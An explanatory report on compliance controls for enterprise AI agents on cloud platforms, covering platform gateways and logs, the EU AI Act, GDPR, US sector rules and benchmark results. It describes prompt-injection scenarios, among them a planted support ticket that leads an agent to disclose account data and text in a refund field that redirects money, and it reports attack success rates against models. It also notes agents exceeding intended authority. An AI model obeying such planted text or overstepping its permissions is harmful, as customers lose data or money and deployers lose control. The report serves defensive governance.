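# AI Agents on Enterprise Cloud Platforms: Compliance Controls and Gaps in Oversight

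## What is an enterprise AI agent, and what does it do on a cloud platform?

An enterprise AI agent is software in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of actions to complete a task for a company. It can return text, as a chatbot does, but it can also update a customer's record, open a support case or pay out money. Companies commonly run their agents on an agent platform, a cloud service from a firm such as Amazon, Microsoft, Google or Salesforce that connects the agents to company systems and lets administrators supervise them. The company's legal duties and its own written rules still apply when software does the work, so the company needs a way to control work that no employee reviews step by step, and to prove afterwards that it did.

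Large companies account for most of the recent growth. In *The state of AI in 2026*, a McKinsey survey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), 40 per cent of respondents from organisations with revenues above $1 billion say they are scaling agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. Among smaller organisations the share stayed at 22 per cent. Official figures on agents are older and much lower. The UK government's *AI Adoption Research* (2025) found that only 7 per cent of businesses using AI used agents. About 16 per cent of UK businesses used AI at the time, so roughly one business in a hundred used agents. That figure is probably out of date. The second wave, the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026), is based on 3,503 telephone interviews from January to April 2026. By then, overall use of AI had doubled to 32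 per cent, according to *Nearly half of real estate businesses now use AI, government survey finds* (Ingham, 2026).

### The agent loop

A language model on its own only produces text. It cannot log in to a database or move money, so an agent needs other software around the model to do these things.

That software starts by giving the model a task, standing instructions and a list of tools, with a note of what each tool does and what details it needs. The model replies with a tool call, which is a request to another system, such as "fetch the account record for this customer". The surrounding software checks that the request has the right form, sends it to that system and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. This loop repeats until the model returns a final answer or the agent reaches a limit on time, cost or number of calls.

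Xu (2026), in *AI Agent Systems*, a survey of agent designs, writes the model's part of the loop as

$$\tilde{a}_t \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid o_t, m_t)$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model, $o_t$ is what the agent has just observed, $m_t$ is what it has retrieved from memory, and $\tilde{a}_t$ is the action it proposes at step $t$. The sign $\sim$ means that the model draws the action from a probability distribution, so the same inputs can lead to different actions. The tilde marks the action as a proposal, which the software in Xu's scheme validates before anything happens in the outside world. Most of the controls that companies place on agents work between the proposal and its execution.

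### Why the changing steps matter for compliance

Companies automated refunds long before they had language models. In older workflow automation, a programmer fixes the steps in advance: read the form, find the order number, compare the date with the return period, pay if the amount is below a limit and otherwise put the case in a clerk's queue. An auditor can read that program, test each branch and know what it will do next month. The program is also rigid, so a customer who types the wrong order number gets an error message.

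An agent given the same case might search by the customer's name, find two likely orders and ask which one the customer means, without anyone having scripted those steps. In *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026) call the ordered series of steps an agent takes in one run a "path". They note that the same agent may take different paths on the same task, and they have seen paths ranging from a handful of steps to thousands. In their view, this variation is what makes the agent useful, so a company cannot simply remove it. A test before launch therefore covers only some of the possible paths, and the agent may take others once it is in use.

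A second difficulty is that an agent's steps can each be permitted but break a rule in combination. Ordinary access controls can miss this because they check one step at a time, such as whether an account may read a table or send email. Kaptein and colleagues' simplest example is a database read, harmless in itself, followed by an email to someone outside the company. Their more elaborate example is a financial institution that must keep its advisory side, which knows about pending deals, apart from its trading side. An advisory agent reads deal data and then hands a task to a trading agent. The trading agent's reply may contain related information, which the advisory agent then holds alongside the restricted data, even though neither agent has exceeded its own permissions.

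The paper is conceptual and contains no measurements, so it does not show how often real agents commit breaches of this kind. Two of its three authors work at Kyvvu, a Dutch company. The core argument does not depend on measurements, because a check that ignores earlier steps cannot enforce a rule about them. Fixed automation can also combine permitted steps into a forbidden result, but a person chose the sequence, and a colleague could have reviewed it before it ran.

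### One refund, from message to transfer

Suppose an imaginary payments company uses an agent to handle refunds. The agent has tools to look up a customer's account, check an order and send money. Company rules allow it to refund up to €200 without anyone's approval. A customer writes that a pair of €120 headphones arrived broken.

The platform opens a session, which is a group of related tool calls that it treats as one piece of work. The software passes the customer's message and the company's instructions to the model. The instructions might be to confirm that the order exists and never to refund more than the customer paid. Instructions are the easiest control to add and the weakest, because they make a bad tool call less likely but can't stop one that the model proposes anyway.

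The model first proposes to look up the account. The customer database accepts only authorized requests, so the agent's software sends an access token with the request. An access token is a string of characters that the receiving system uses to check who is making the request and what they may do. It usually expires after a while. The token belongs to an identity, which is the next place where the company can apply a control. Sometimes an agent uses the permissions of the person it is working for, which is called delegated access. AWS's *Release notes* (AWS is Amazon's cloud business) describe a token exchange that lets an agent reach protected resources on behalf of a signed-in user. The refund agent works with no employee present, so it has its own access, meaning permissions that the company gave to the agent itself. If those permissions cover only customer accounts, orders and refunds,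 the agent cannot reach the payroll system, whatever the model proposes.

The order check confirms a €120 purchase, and the model proposes a tool call to refund €120. The call passes through a gateway, a checkpoint outside the agent where the platform can refuse it before it reaches the payment system. The platform checks the call against the company's policies, which are machine-readable rules that permit or forbid tool calls. For example, a policy might forbid any refund larger than the order price.

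A refund of €450 would also go through an approval step, where the agent must wait for a person to allow the action. Xu classes payments as high-risk, irreversible operations that should trigger extra verification or human confirmation, whereas read-only queries can run with little checking. According to *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control* (Wheatley, 2026), most businesses still have a person review an agent's critical decisions, and many users feel that this defeats the purpose of automation. A €120 refund doesn't need approval, so the payment system sends the money, the confirmation goes back to the model, and the model writes a reply to the customer.

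The platform logs the agent's steps as the agent runs. If the log is complete enough, it serves as an audit trail, a record from which someone can later reconstruct what the agent did and under whose authority. Unlike the other controls, the log does not prevent the agent from taking any action while it is running.

Now suppose the payment system sends the money but its confirmation gets lost. The model receives no result and proposes the refund again. The agent has permission to send money, and €120 is below the approval limit and no more than the price of the order, so the second transfer passes the same checks as the first. The customer receives €240 for a €120 purchase. A control can catch this only if it takes the earlier transfer into account.

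Outsiders can also deliberately change what an agent does by planting text that it reads and mistakes for instructions, which is called prompt injection. It works because the company's instructions, the customer's message and tool results all reach the model as text, and the model cannot reliably tell which parts to follow. Kaptein and colleagues describe a customer service agent that retrieves a support ticket containing hidden instructions, follows them and discloses account data. Retrieving tickets and answering queries are both normal work for such an agent.

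For the refund agent, the planted text might be in the "reason for return" field of an order and say that the company has approved a refund of €110 to a different bank account. The attacker doesn't need to break into anything, because the real agent makes the request with a valid token. The amount is also too small to need approval. A policy that caps refunds at the price of the order would let the request through, but if the company had also written a policy that allows refunds only to the card or account that paid for the order, that policy would stop it.

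### What the platforms supply

The large platforms offer much the same parts under different names. The table draws on the vendors' own descriptions: AWS's *What is Amazon Bedrock AgentCore?*, Google Cloud's *Govern your agents*, Microsoft's (2026) announcement and product overview of Agent 365, and Krishnaprasad's account of Salesforce's system in *Building an Enterprise Agent Platform*.

| Platform | Identity | Where the platform can block an action | Records |
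|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock AgentCore | AgentCore Identity | Gateway, together with Policy | AgentCore Observability |
| Microsoft Agent 365 | Entra Agent ID, one for each agent | Entra access and network controls; Defender for threats | Purview, for audits of agent activity |
| Google Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform | Agent Identity | Agent Gateway | Agent Observability |
| Salesforce Agentforce | The user's or the agent's identity, carried through each step | A shared layer for data access; MuleSoft for calls to other systems | Traces collected in Data 360 |

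Amazon's service can run the whole agent loop for a customer, who specifies a model, the instructions and the tools. Its Policy component works with the gateway to intercept tool calls before they execute. AWS's *Latest AgentCore innovations help customers build, deploy, and scale production-ready AI agents* (2025) stresses that these controls operate outside the agent's code. Otherwise, an agent that can write and run code might bypass them. On 1 December 2026, Amazon added a preview of AWS Greenlight. Customers state their rules in ordinary language, and the service turns them into deterministic rules, as Haranas (2026) describes in *AWS re:Invent 2026 Wrap-Up*.

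On Microsoft's platform, developers build agents in Microsoft Foundry or Copilot Studio, and administrators supervise them in a separate product, Agent 365, which became generally available on 1 May 2026 at $15 per user per month. With that release, Microsoft also began previewing a feature that lists agents running on Amazon's and Google's platforms in the same register as its own. A company may therefore supervise an agent from one vendor's platform while the agent runs on another's.

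On Google's platform, an agent cannot connect to anything until an administrator explicitly grants access. A filter called Model Armor scans prompts and tool responses for prompt injection. Customers can also write plain-language rules against combinations of tools that are unsafe even when each step is permitted on its own. Google made its agent runtime, identity service, gateway and register generally available in July 2026. Clark (2026) writes in *What's new in Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* that agents can now run continuously for up to seven days, and that Google ties an agent's access to the runtime it works in to reduce the danger from stolen tokens.

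Salesforce's agents work from the customer records it already holds for its clients. According to Krishnaprasad, requests for data pass through the same layer of checks whether they come from a person, another program or an agent, so an agent retrieves only what the access rules allow, however it phrases the request. ServiceNow sells agents that work on the IT and staff requests that large companies handle with its software.

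All of this comes from companies with a product to sell. It is good evidence of which controls a customer can switch on, but not of how well those controls work or how many customers use them.

### Who does what

More than one company is usually involved in building and running an agent. The model developer trains the language model, which shapes how it tends to respond to instructions, including planted ones. The platform provider sells and operates the runtime, identity service, gateway and logs that make up the agent platform. The deployer, here the payments company, uses the agent in its business. It picks the model, writes the instructions, connects the tools, grants the permissions and sets the policies. It may also name a sponsor, an employee who is accountable for the agent within the company.

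One firm can fill two of these roles. Google develops the Gemini models and sells a platform, and Amazon does the same with its Nova models. But Amazon's AgentCore also runs models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Mistral, and Salesforce sends some of its customers' requests to outside model providers, which it bars from keeping the data. In the refund case, a model from Anthropic might propose the second €120 transfer, and Amazon's gateway might allow it under policies the payments company wrote. Amazon cannot know that the company refunds each order only once unless the company puts that into a policy, and the company cannot retrain the model.

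## What do the law and a company's own rules require of an automated workflow?

The payments company writes the policies for its refund agent, but some of the rules those policies have to express come from law. Which laws apply depends mostly on what the software decides and about whom. Suppose the same company receives 400 applications for a customer support job and hands them to a second agent. This agent reads each CV, checks certificates, scores the applicants and books interviews with a recruiter for the ten it ranks highest. The two agents are technically much alike, each with a model, some tools, a gateway and a log, but the company has far heavier legal duties when it uses the screening agent.

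### When the EU AI Act treats an agent as high-risk

The European Union's AI Act sets many duties for systems it classes as high-risk. A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a medical device, but this rarely applies to an office agent. It can also be high-risk because its use appears in Annex III, a closed list covering eight areas that include education, credit, public benefits and employment. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives CV-sorting software as an example. The screening agent is therefore high-risk, but the refund agent is not, because Annex III does not list refunds.

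The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, go into much more detail and explicitly mention agents. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the AI Act means.

Under the European Commission's draft, human involvement does not affect whether a use falls within Annex III, because only the system's intended purpose counts. A company therefore cannot keep its agent out of the high-risk class just by having a recruiter in the process. For example, the Commission classes a tool that ranks candidates as high-risk even when recruiters remain free to overrule it, because its scores are a primary input to the decision.

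The Act exempts some systems that work in a listed area without materially influencing the outcome. The exemption covers systems that perform a narrow procedural task, improve work that a person has already finished, check past decisions for inconsistencies, or prepare for an assessment. Booking interviews and confirming a candidate's professional membership against an official register both qualify, but scoring candidates does not. The exemption never covers a system that profiles people, which means automatically evaluating personal aspects such as their performance, reliability or behaviour.

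Splitting the work among several agents would not avoid the high-risk classification either. Where linked parts together influence a decision about a person, the Commission would assess them as a single system, and the draft extends this to agents that coordinate through linked actions. If a company gave bookings to one agent, certificate checks to another and scoring to a third, it could not treat only the third as high-risk if all three influenced the decision. A part keeps its exemption only if it is separable and feeds nothing into the assessment. This reasoning resembles Kaptein and colleagues' argument about paths.

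Another passage in the draft could apply to much more than hiring tools. Under it, a system's intended purpose includes high-risk uses if the vendor presents the system as useful for almost anything and does not consistently exclude those uses. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the sales material contradicts that exclusion. The law firm Hogan Lovells calls this a very significant expansion that could bring general-purpose agents, and the companies using them, under the high-risk rules. The concern is fair because vendors do sell agent platforms for almost any task, though the final wording may be narrower.

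The Act divides its duties between a "provider", who develops a system and markets it or puts it into service under its own name, and a "deployer", who uses it. The provider in this sense need not be the company that runs the cloud platform. If the payments company builds its own screening agent on Amazon's platform, it is probably both provider and deployer, with the duties of each. Under Article 25, a company can also take on the provider's obligations by changing a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk, for example by buying a general agent and using it for hiring.

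### What the Act demands on logs and human oversight

Under Article 12, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, a law firm's copy of the text, the logs must help identify situations in which the system presents a risk or has changed substantially, and support monitoring once it is in use. The article prescribes the contents of a log entry only for remote biometric identification. A company using a screening agent has to work out for itself whether those purposes require logging every tool call, every document the model read, or something less.

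*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, argues that ordinary system logs do not meet the article's requirements where people and AI work together, because inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors do not show who delegated what to whom, or whether the person in charge exercised any oversight. No court has ruled on this interpretation of the law. It fits the screening case, where a log could show that a recruiter clicked "approve" but not which applications the recruiter had seen.

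Article 19 of the Act requires the provider to keep the logs for at least six months, and Article 26 requires the same of the deployer. Each must keep only the logs under its control. On an agent platform, the tool-call logs may be in the deployer's account while the model developer holds other records, or none, so the company needs to find out who holds which records before it needs them as evidence.

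Responsibility for human oversight is also split between the provider and the deployer. Article 14 covers design. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must supply a system that lets its overseers understand its limits, notice anomalies and stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. They must also be able to disregard or reverse an output and to stop the system. Article 26 requires the company deploying the system to assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it. Neither article requires a person to approve every decision a screening agent makes.

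According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the deployer must also follow the instructions for use and monitor the system. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk of the kind the Act describes, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. An employer must tell workers and their representatives before it uses a high-risk system at the workplace, and must tell job applicants that such a system is helping to decide about them.

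*EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, says that evidence of oversight should include a named reviewer, that person's decision authority, the trigger for intervening, an escalation route and a record of what happens when the system behaves abnormally. It adds that mid-sized companies usually have a retention policy but often cannot prove that it covers the AI system.

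### Which dates are in force

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation of 8 July 2026, moved the start of the Annex III rules from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the start of the rules for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, it entered into force on 27 July, six days before the old deadline. The IAPP article, Kaptein and colleagues' paper and many other publications from before that summer give the old deadline, which was correct when they were written.

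Lawmakers gave late technical standards as one reason for the delay. A system that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the matching legal requirement, so companies had been waiting for these standards. According to the latest update of the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, the standards bodies had published one standard, on quality management, by October 2026 and were still developing the rest. A company designing an agent's logs now therefore has the general wording of Article 12 to work from, but no harmonised standard.

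The high-risk rules will apply to systems already in service before the new date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Public authorities' systems must comply by August 2030 even if their design stays the same. A private company that launches a screening agent in November 2027 could run it outside those rules until its design changes significantly. That may not be long, since companies keep changing an agent's model, instructions and tools. The amended article gives no example of a significant change.

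One duty under the Act already applies to the refund agent. The company that builds such an agent must design it so that customers know they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, points out that the postponement does not cover this transparency duty, which applies to AI that interacts directly with people.

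### Data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) now applies to both agents. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company may still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, a law allows them, or the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the company must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision.

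The regulation's preamble mentions online recruiting without human intervention as an example. In the screening case, the recruiter meets ten applicants, but the agent turns down the other 390 without anyone reading their applications. Having the recruiter approve the full ranking may not fix this. In *SCHUFA* (2023), the Court of Justice held that a credit agency's automated score was itself an automated decision because lenders relied heavily on it. The agent's score could likewise count as an automated decision if the recruiter always follows it.

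It is less clear whether the restriction covers the refund agent. A customer with broken headphones may have a legal right to the money, so a refusal could count as a legal effect, even though losing €120 seldom affects anyone seriously. A cautious company would let customers appeal a refusal to an employee. The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has loosened the restriction on solely automated decisions for most personal data, but it still requires safeguards. It defines these decisions as ones with no meaningful human involvement.

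Under the GDPR's accountability principle, the company that decides why and how to use personal data (the "controller") must comply and be able to show that it does. For example, it must show that its agent used personal data only for a stated purpose and took no more than it needed. This is difficult when the agent can search every customer record to settle one refund, even if it never does.

A controller that uses a cloud service also needs a contract under Article 28. The supplier, or "processor", may handle the data only on documented instructions, needs permission to bring in further processors, and must give the controller the information it needs to check compliance. Such contracts are based on the assumption that the company knows in advance where its data will go. But an agent with web search and translation tools chooses between them as it works, and may send a customer's message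 to a firm that no contract covers. The practical solution is to limit the agent to tools whose operators have already signed a contract.

### United States: finance, health records and brokers

The United States has no general federal statute of this kind, so the rules for an agent depend on the sector where it is used. For a company with shares listed in New York, the most important law is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Management must assess each year whether the company's internal control over financial reporting is effective, and for larger companies an outside auditor must give an opinion on it. The Securities and Exchange Commission defines this control as a process that gives reasonable assurance that the accounts are reliable, which includes keeping accurate records of transactions and making payments only with the authorization of management and directors.

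That definition does not require a person to authorize each payment. Management can approve a class of transactions in advance, such as refunds up to €200 on confirmed orders, and software can apply the rule. Management has to show that the rule held in practice, and a €120 refund paid twice is also an error in the accounts. An auditor would not be concerned by one duplicate, but might be concerned by a fault that could keep causing them without anybody noticing.

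Hospitals, insurers and their contractors must follow the security rule of HIPAA, the health privacy law. The rule requires mechanisms that "record and examine activity" in systems holding electronic health information, so storing logs that nobody reviews is not enough. It also requires each user to have a unique name or number. A hospital that lets several agents share one service account would struggle to tell which of them opened a patient's file.

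Rule 3110 of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, requires firms to supervise their staff and business. FINRA's 2026 oversight report, published in December 2025, warns that AI agents may act without human validation, exceed the authority the user intended, and take so many steps that their results become hard to trace. It suggests that firms consider how to monitor an agent's access, where to require human oversight, and how to track and restrict the agent's actions. The report creates no new obligations, but Rule 3110 is binding, and an examiner may well ask a firm what it did about risks FINRA had described.

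### California and Colorado on automated decisions

Two states have rules that bear directly on the screening agent. California's privacy regulator adopted regulations on automated decision-making technology in 2025. Businesses already using the technology for significant decisions, which include those about hiring, pay, lending, housing, education and health care, must comply by 1 January 2027. They must notify people beforehand, explain on request how they used the technology, and let people opt out, with exceptions that include some hiring tools. The regulations also cover decisions about financial services, which include transmitting funds, so the payments company should get legal advice before assuming that its refund agent is exempt.

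The California rules apply only where technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. Human involvement counts only if the person knows how to interpret the output, reviews it together with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. This is unusually concrete for a legal test, and a company can design an approval step almost directly from it.

Colorado passed a broader law on high-risk AI in 2024 but replaced it before it took effect. The governor signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) explains that the new law drops the earlier one's internal governance requirements in favour of transparency and consumer rights. It still requires notice, record-keeping and human review, according to Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces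 2024 AI law*. Proskauer's *Colorado's AI Law Gets Major Rewrite* says employers will need to check tools they use for hiring, promotion, pay and performance management.

Colorado's new AI law has a start date of 1 January 2027, but enforcement may come later. According to Skadden's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (2026), the date depends on the attorney general finishing the necessary rules. LawFuel reported in mid-2026 that a court stay in a lawsuit by the AI company xAI prevents enforcement until 14 days after a ruling on xAI's request for an injunction, which xAI will file only once the rules are final.

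Colorado's threshold is lower than California's. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), the law applies when a tool "materially influences" a consequential decision, so it can apply even when a human makes that decision. Suppose a recruiter at the payments company now reads all 400 applications alongside the agent's scores and can overrule any of them. California's rules would probably no longer apply, and neither would Article 22 of the GDPR, provided the recruiter really exercises judgement. Colorado's law would still apply if the scores materially influenced the decisions, and the agent would remain high-risk under the EU AI Act.

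### Guidance written for agents

All of these laws predate agents or deal with AI in general. Three public bodies published material specifically on agents in early 2026, and none of it is binding.

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority issued its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January. The framework advises companies to assess and limit an agent's risks before launch, especially by restricting its tools and data, and to keep named people accountable for it. It also advises them to define checkpoints where a person must approve an action, such as an irreversible one. It covers technical controls and user training as well. Of the three, this framework comes closest to something a company could adopt as it stands.

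The UK Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, published a report on agentic AI in the same month. The report is an early view of the technology and not formal guidance, but the law it discusses is binding. Its main message is that organisations remain responsible for the personal data their agents use, even when the agents act autonomously. It highlights the risks of companies defining purposes too broadly, giving agents access to more data than a task needs, and being unsure who is controller and who is processor when several firms supply parts of one agent.

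In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) started an initiative on agent standards in February 2026. Its cybersecurity centre also published a concept paper on how organisations should identify agents, give them permissions and link their actions to a person. The centre asked for comments on the paper, which set no requirements.

### The company's own rules

Company rules cover much of what the laws leave open. For example, no statute obliges the payments company to require approval for refunds above €200. But such rules are only partly voluntary for a listed company, because they are among the controls that management assesses and auditors test under Sarbanes-Oxley.

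Separation of duties is the oldest of these requirements. No single person should control a transaction from beginning to end, so the clerk who enters a supplier's bank details may not also approve payments to that supplier. Fraud then takes two people, and a mistake has to get past both. Giving one agent the tools for both tasks breaks this rule. The company can divide the tasks between two agents with separate identities and permissions, but if both run on the same model and read the same invoice, text planted in the invoice may mislead both, whereas two clerks are more likely to judge it differently. Delegated access creates another gap, because an agent can prepare a payment under its own access and then approve it with a manager's permissions. The access system accepts the approval even though no second person has reviewed the payment.

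A company needs to rewrite its spending limits when software does the spending. A limit of €200 per refund works for a clerk partly because a clerk can handle only so many cases in a day. An agent could pay 300 refunds of €190 overnight, a total of €57,000, without exceeding that limit. The company therefore also needs cumulative limits per customer and per day, and a system outside the agent has to track the totals.

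The law sets both lower and upper limits on how long a company keeps records. The AI Act will require the company to keep the screening agent's logs for at least six months, and California's employment regulations already require records from automated hiring systems to be kept for four years. But the GDPR forbids keeping personal data for longer than is necessary for the purpose of processing it. If the agent's log contains the full text of every CV, the company may delete an application from its recruiting system on schedule and still hold a copy in the log.

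Under change control, nobody alters a working system until someone else has tested and approved the change, and every change is recorded. Companies usually apply it to program code, but a new sentence in an agent's instructions, a reworded tool description or an updated model can change the agent's behaviour as much as new code would. The payments company may not be the one updating the model, so it needs to lock the model version where the platform allows this and repeat its tests where it doesn't.

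### From duty to control

The table matches the main duties with the controls companies use to meet them. Having a control in place does not prove that it works.

| Duty | Source and force | Control meant to meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Record events automatically; keep logs for at least six months | AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26: binding for Annex III uses from 2 December 2027 | Platform logs with a set retention period |
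| Let competent people monitor, overrule and stop the system | AI Act, Articles 14 and 26: same date | Approval step, stop function, named and trained reviewer |
| Tell people that they are dealing with AI | AI Act, Article 50: binding now | Notice at the start of the conversation |
| Offer human intervention in solely automated decisions | GDPR, Article 22: binding now | Approval step before the decision, or appeal to an employee |
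| Use only necessary data and be able to prove it | GDPR, Article 5: binding now | Permissions limited to the task; audit trail |
| Keep suppliers to documented instructions | GDPR, Article 28: binding now | Processor contract; list of permitted tools |
| Pay out only with management's authorization | Sarbanes-Oxley: binding on companies that report to the SEC | Spending policy at the gateway; approval step above the limit |
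| Record and examine activity; identify each user | HIPAA: binding on health organisations and their contractors | Separate identity for each agent; regular log review |
| Supervise the business | FINRA Rule 3110: binding on brokers; the 2026 report adds no duties | Monitoring, approval steps, limits on actions |
| Give notice, explanation and opt-out | California: binding, with compliance due by 1 January 2027 | Notice before use; a route that bypasses the agent |
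| Give notice, keep records, offer human review | Colorado: due from 1 January 2027, enforcement date uncertain | Notice, decision record, human reviewer |
| Keep a named person accountable | Singapore's framework: voluntary | Sponsor for each agent |
| Separate duties | Company rule | Different agents with different permissions; policy that takes earlier steps into account |
| Control changes | Company rule | Fixed versions of model, instructions and tools; repeat tests |

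### Where the texts assume a person

Several of these duties become unclear when an agent does the work, usually because the drafters assumed a person would be involved at some point.

Article 14 of the AI Act suits a system whose recommendation a person reads and then accepts or rejects. The screening agent produces thousands of intermediate results before there is any ranking to read. Early on, it may search for the phrase "customer service" and miss applicants who wrote "client support". The recruiter can reverse the final ranking but is unlikely to notice a search made 200 steps earlier. Kaptein and colleagues make the same objection to human approval in general: the steps leading up to approval may already contain a violation. They also think that the Act's high-risk rules "effectively demand proper orchestration" of agents. The articles don't go that far, since a company could log events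 and appoint a reviewer without checking any sequence of steps.

Article 22 of the GDPR is hard to apply to agents because it refers to "a decision", and an agent may make many in one workflow. The article doesn't specify whether an early step, such as a search, counts as one. Article 26 of the AI Act makes the deployer responsible for the quality of input data to the extent that it controls that data. When an agent chooses its own web searches, the company controls the search tool but not the results.

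FINRA's supervision rule covers a firm's "associated persons", who are human beings, and requires the firm to assign each registered person to a supervisor. An AI agent that places orders is not a registered person, but the firm is still responsible for supervising the business. The rule does not make clear whether someone must supervise the agent like a junior broker or only approve it as software. HIPAA defines a user as a "person or entity" with authorized access, which is even less clear about software that acts on a doctor's behalf.

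Officials have started to address AI agents, but not yet in much detail. A new annex in the Digital Omnibus lists "Agentic AI" among emerging technologies, but only to define which systems a certification body may assess. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that members of the AI Act's Advisory Forum discussed two possible topics for their future advice, agents and AI companions, at a meeting on 16 November 2026.

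## Is it enough to instruct an agent to follow the rules and test it beforehand?

The payments company can apply these rules most quickly by writing them into its agents' instructions and running some tests before launch. Both steps reduce breaches, but a company whose agents handle thousands of cases a day should still expect some.

### Company rules as instructions

A company usually puts its rules in the system prompt, a text that the agent's software places before every conversation. The refund agent's prompt might state the return period, the €200 limit, the order of the checks and the cases to hand to an employee. A manager can change the prompt in minutes without a programmer. It can also include rules that are hard to turn into a machine-readable policy, such as "do not press customers to take a voucher instead of cash".

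Code that compares an amount with €200 gives the same result every time. An instruction to an agent only makes a forbidden tool call less likely, and an ambiguous rule or a persuasive customer can make the call more likely again.

### How often agents follow the rules

Researchers have measured how well agents follow rules since 2024, when Sierra, a company that sells customer service agents, released tau-bench. In this test, a model plays the customer, the agent gets written rules and a set of tools, and a program checks the database at the end. ST-WebAgentBench, from researchers at IBM, tested agents that operate websites and gave full credit only for tasks completed without breaking a rule. Salesforce's CRMArena-Pro followed in 2025 and included tests of whether agents keep customer data confidential. The models first tested on these benchmarks are long out of date, but researchers still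 use tau-bench's successor, tau2-bench.

*PolicyGuide* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) ran OpenAI's GPT 5.4 four times on each tau2-bench task, with the rules in its instructions as the only control.

| Type of company | Tasks | Success in a single run | Success in all four runs | Success in all four runs where the agent must refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 50 | 64% | 46% | 75% (24 tasks) |
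| Retail | 114 | 80% | 60% | 86% (7 tasks) |
| Telecom | 114 | 38% | 19% | 44% (43 tasks) |

An agent can fail a task without breaking a rule, for example by leaving a permitted change unfinished. The last column comes closer to measuring compliance because it covers tasks in which the customer wants something the rules forbid. OpenAI has since released stronger models, so the figures probably understate how well an agent launched today would perform.

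If every airline task had the same 64 per cent chance of success, only about 17 per cent would succeed four times in a row, but 46 per cent did. The failures must therefore be concentrated in certain tasks, while others succeed nearly every time. This helps testers, because repeated failures are easier to find than rare ones.

The telecom rules were the hardest to follow, probably because 54 per cent of their requirements prescribe an order of steps, compared with about 4 or 5 per cent for the other two companies. More detailed instructions didn't reliably help. Kang and colleagues turned the rules into a step-by-step chart and added it to the agent's instructions. The number of tasks the agent completed in all four runs rose from 10 to 13 out of 40 for telecom, but fell from 23 to 14 out of 40 for retail. When a second model used the chart to track the agent's progress and remind it of the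 next step, the agent completed 27 telecom tasks and 29 retail tasks in all four runs.

The problem extends beyond OpenAI's models. *PolicyGuard* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) found that having a second model check the agent's work raised the rate of success in all four airline runs by 12 percentage points for GPT 5.4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and by 6 points for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. How the agent receives its rules can matter more than which model it uses. *Beyond IVR* (Balaji, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) compared fixed instructions with instructions adapted to the current step across 703 customer support conversations. The small model GPT-4o-mini followed the rules better with adapted instructions than the larger GPT-4o did with fixed ones.

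### Resistance to planted instructions

The customers in most of these tests were not attackers. For prompt injection, the best public figures come from system cards, the documents in which developers report their tests of a new model. Anthropic's cards use a benchmark that the security firm Gray Swan built from attacks submitted in public competitions. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe an earlier competition of this kind in a paper with co-authors from OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and the British and American governments' AI testing institutes. The attacks try to make an agent do irreversible harm, such as leaking private data or sending money.

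In its September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic reports that attackers succeeded 0.1 per cent of the time with one try and 1.0 per cent with 15. The best model from another company, Gemini 3.7 Flash, was at 9.2 per cent after 15 tries, and most others were between 24 and 53 per cent. Models have improved quickly. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, attackers with ten tries broke through that model 33.6 per cent of the time on an older Gray Swan test.

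However, a low score on a fixed set of attacks can be misleading, as Anthropic itself warns. The table compares Claude Opus 5's results in Anthropic's July and September cards.

| Test of Claude Opus 5 | Card | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan benchmark, 28 scenarios, within 15 tries | July | 2.0% |
| Gray Swan benchmark, 37 scenarios, within 15 tries | September | 4.8% |
| Automated attacker on coding tasks, per try | July | 0.56% |
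| The same attacker, per try | September | 2.68% |
| A stronger automated attacker, per try | September | 90.93% |
| The stronger attacker, with a filter that scans tool results | September | 18.21% |

The stronger attacker had unusual advantages. Gray Swan trained it on the same 40 scenarios it was tested on and gave it 200 tries at each. A criminal would not normally know the company's set-up and might be noticed after a few failures. Still, the result shows that a model that resists nearly all known attacks can be highly vulnerable to new ones.

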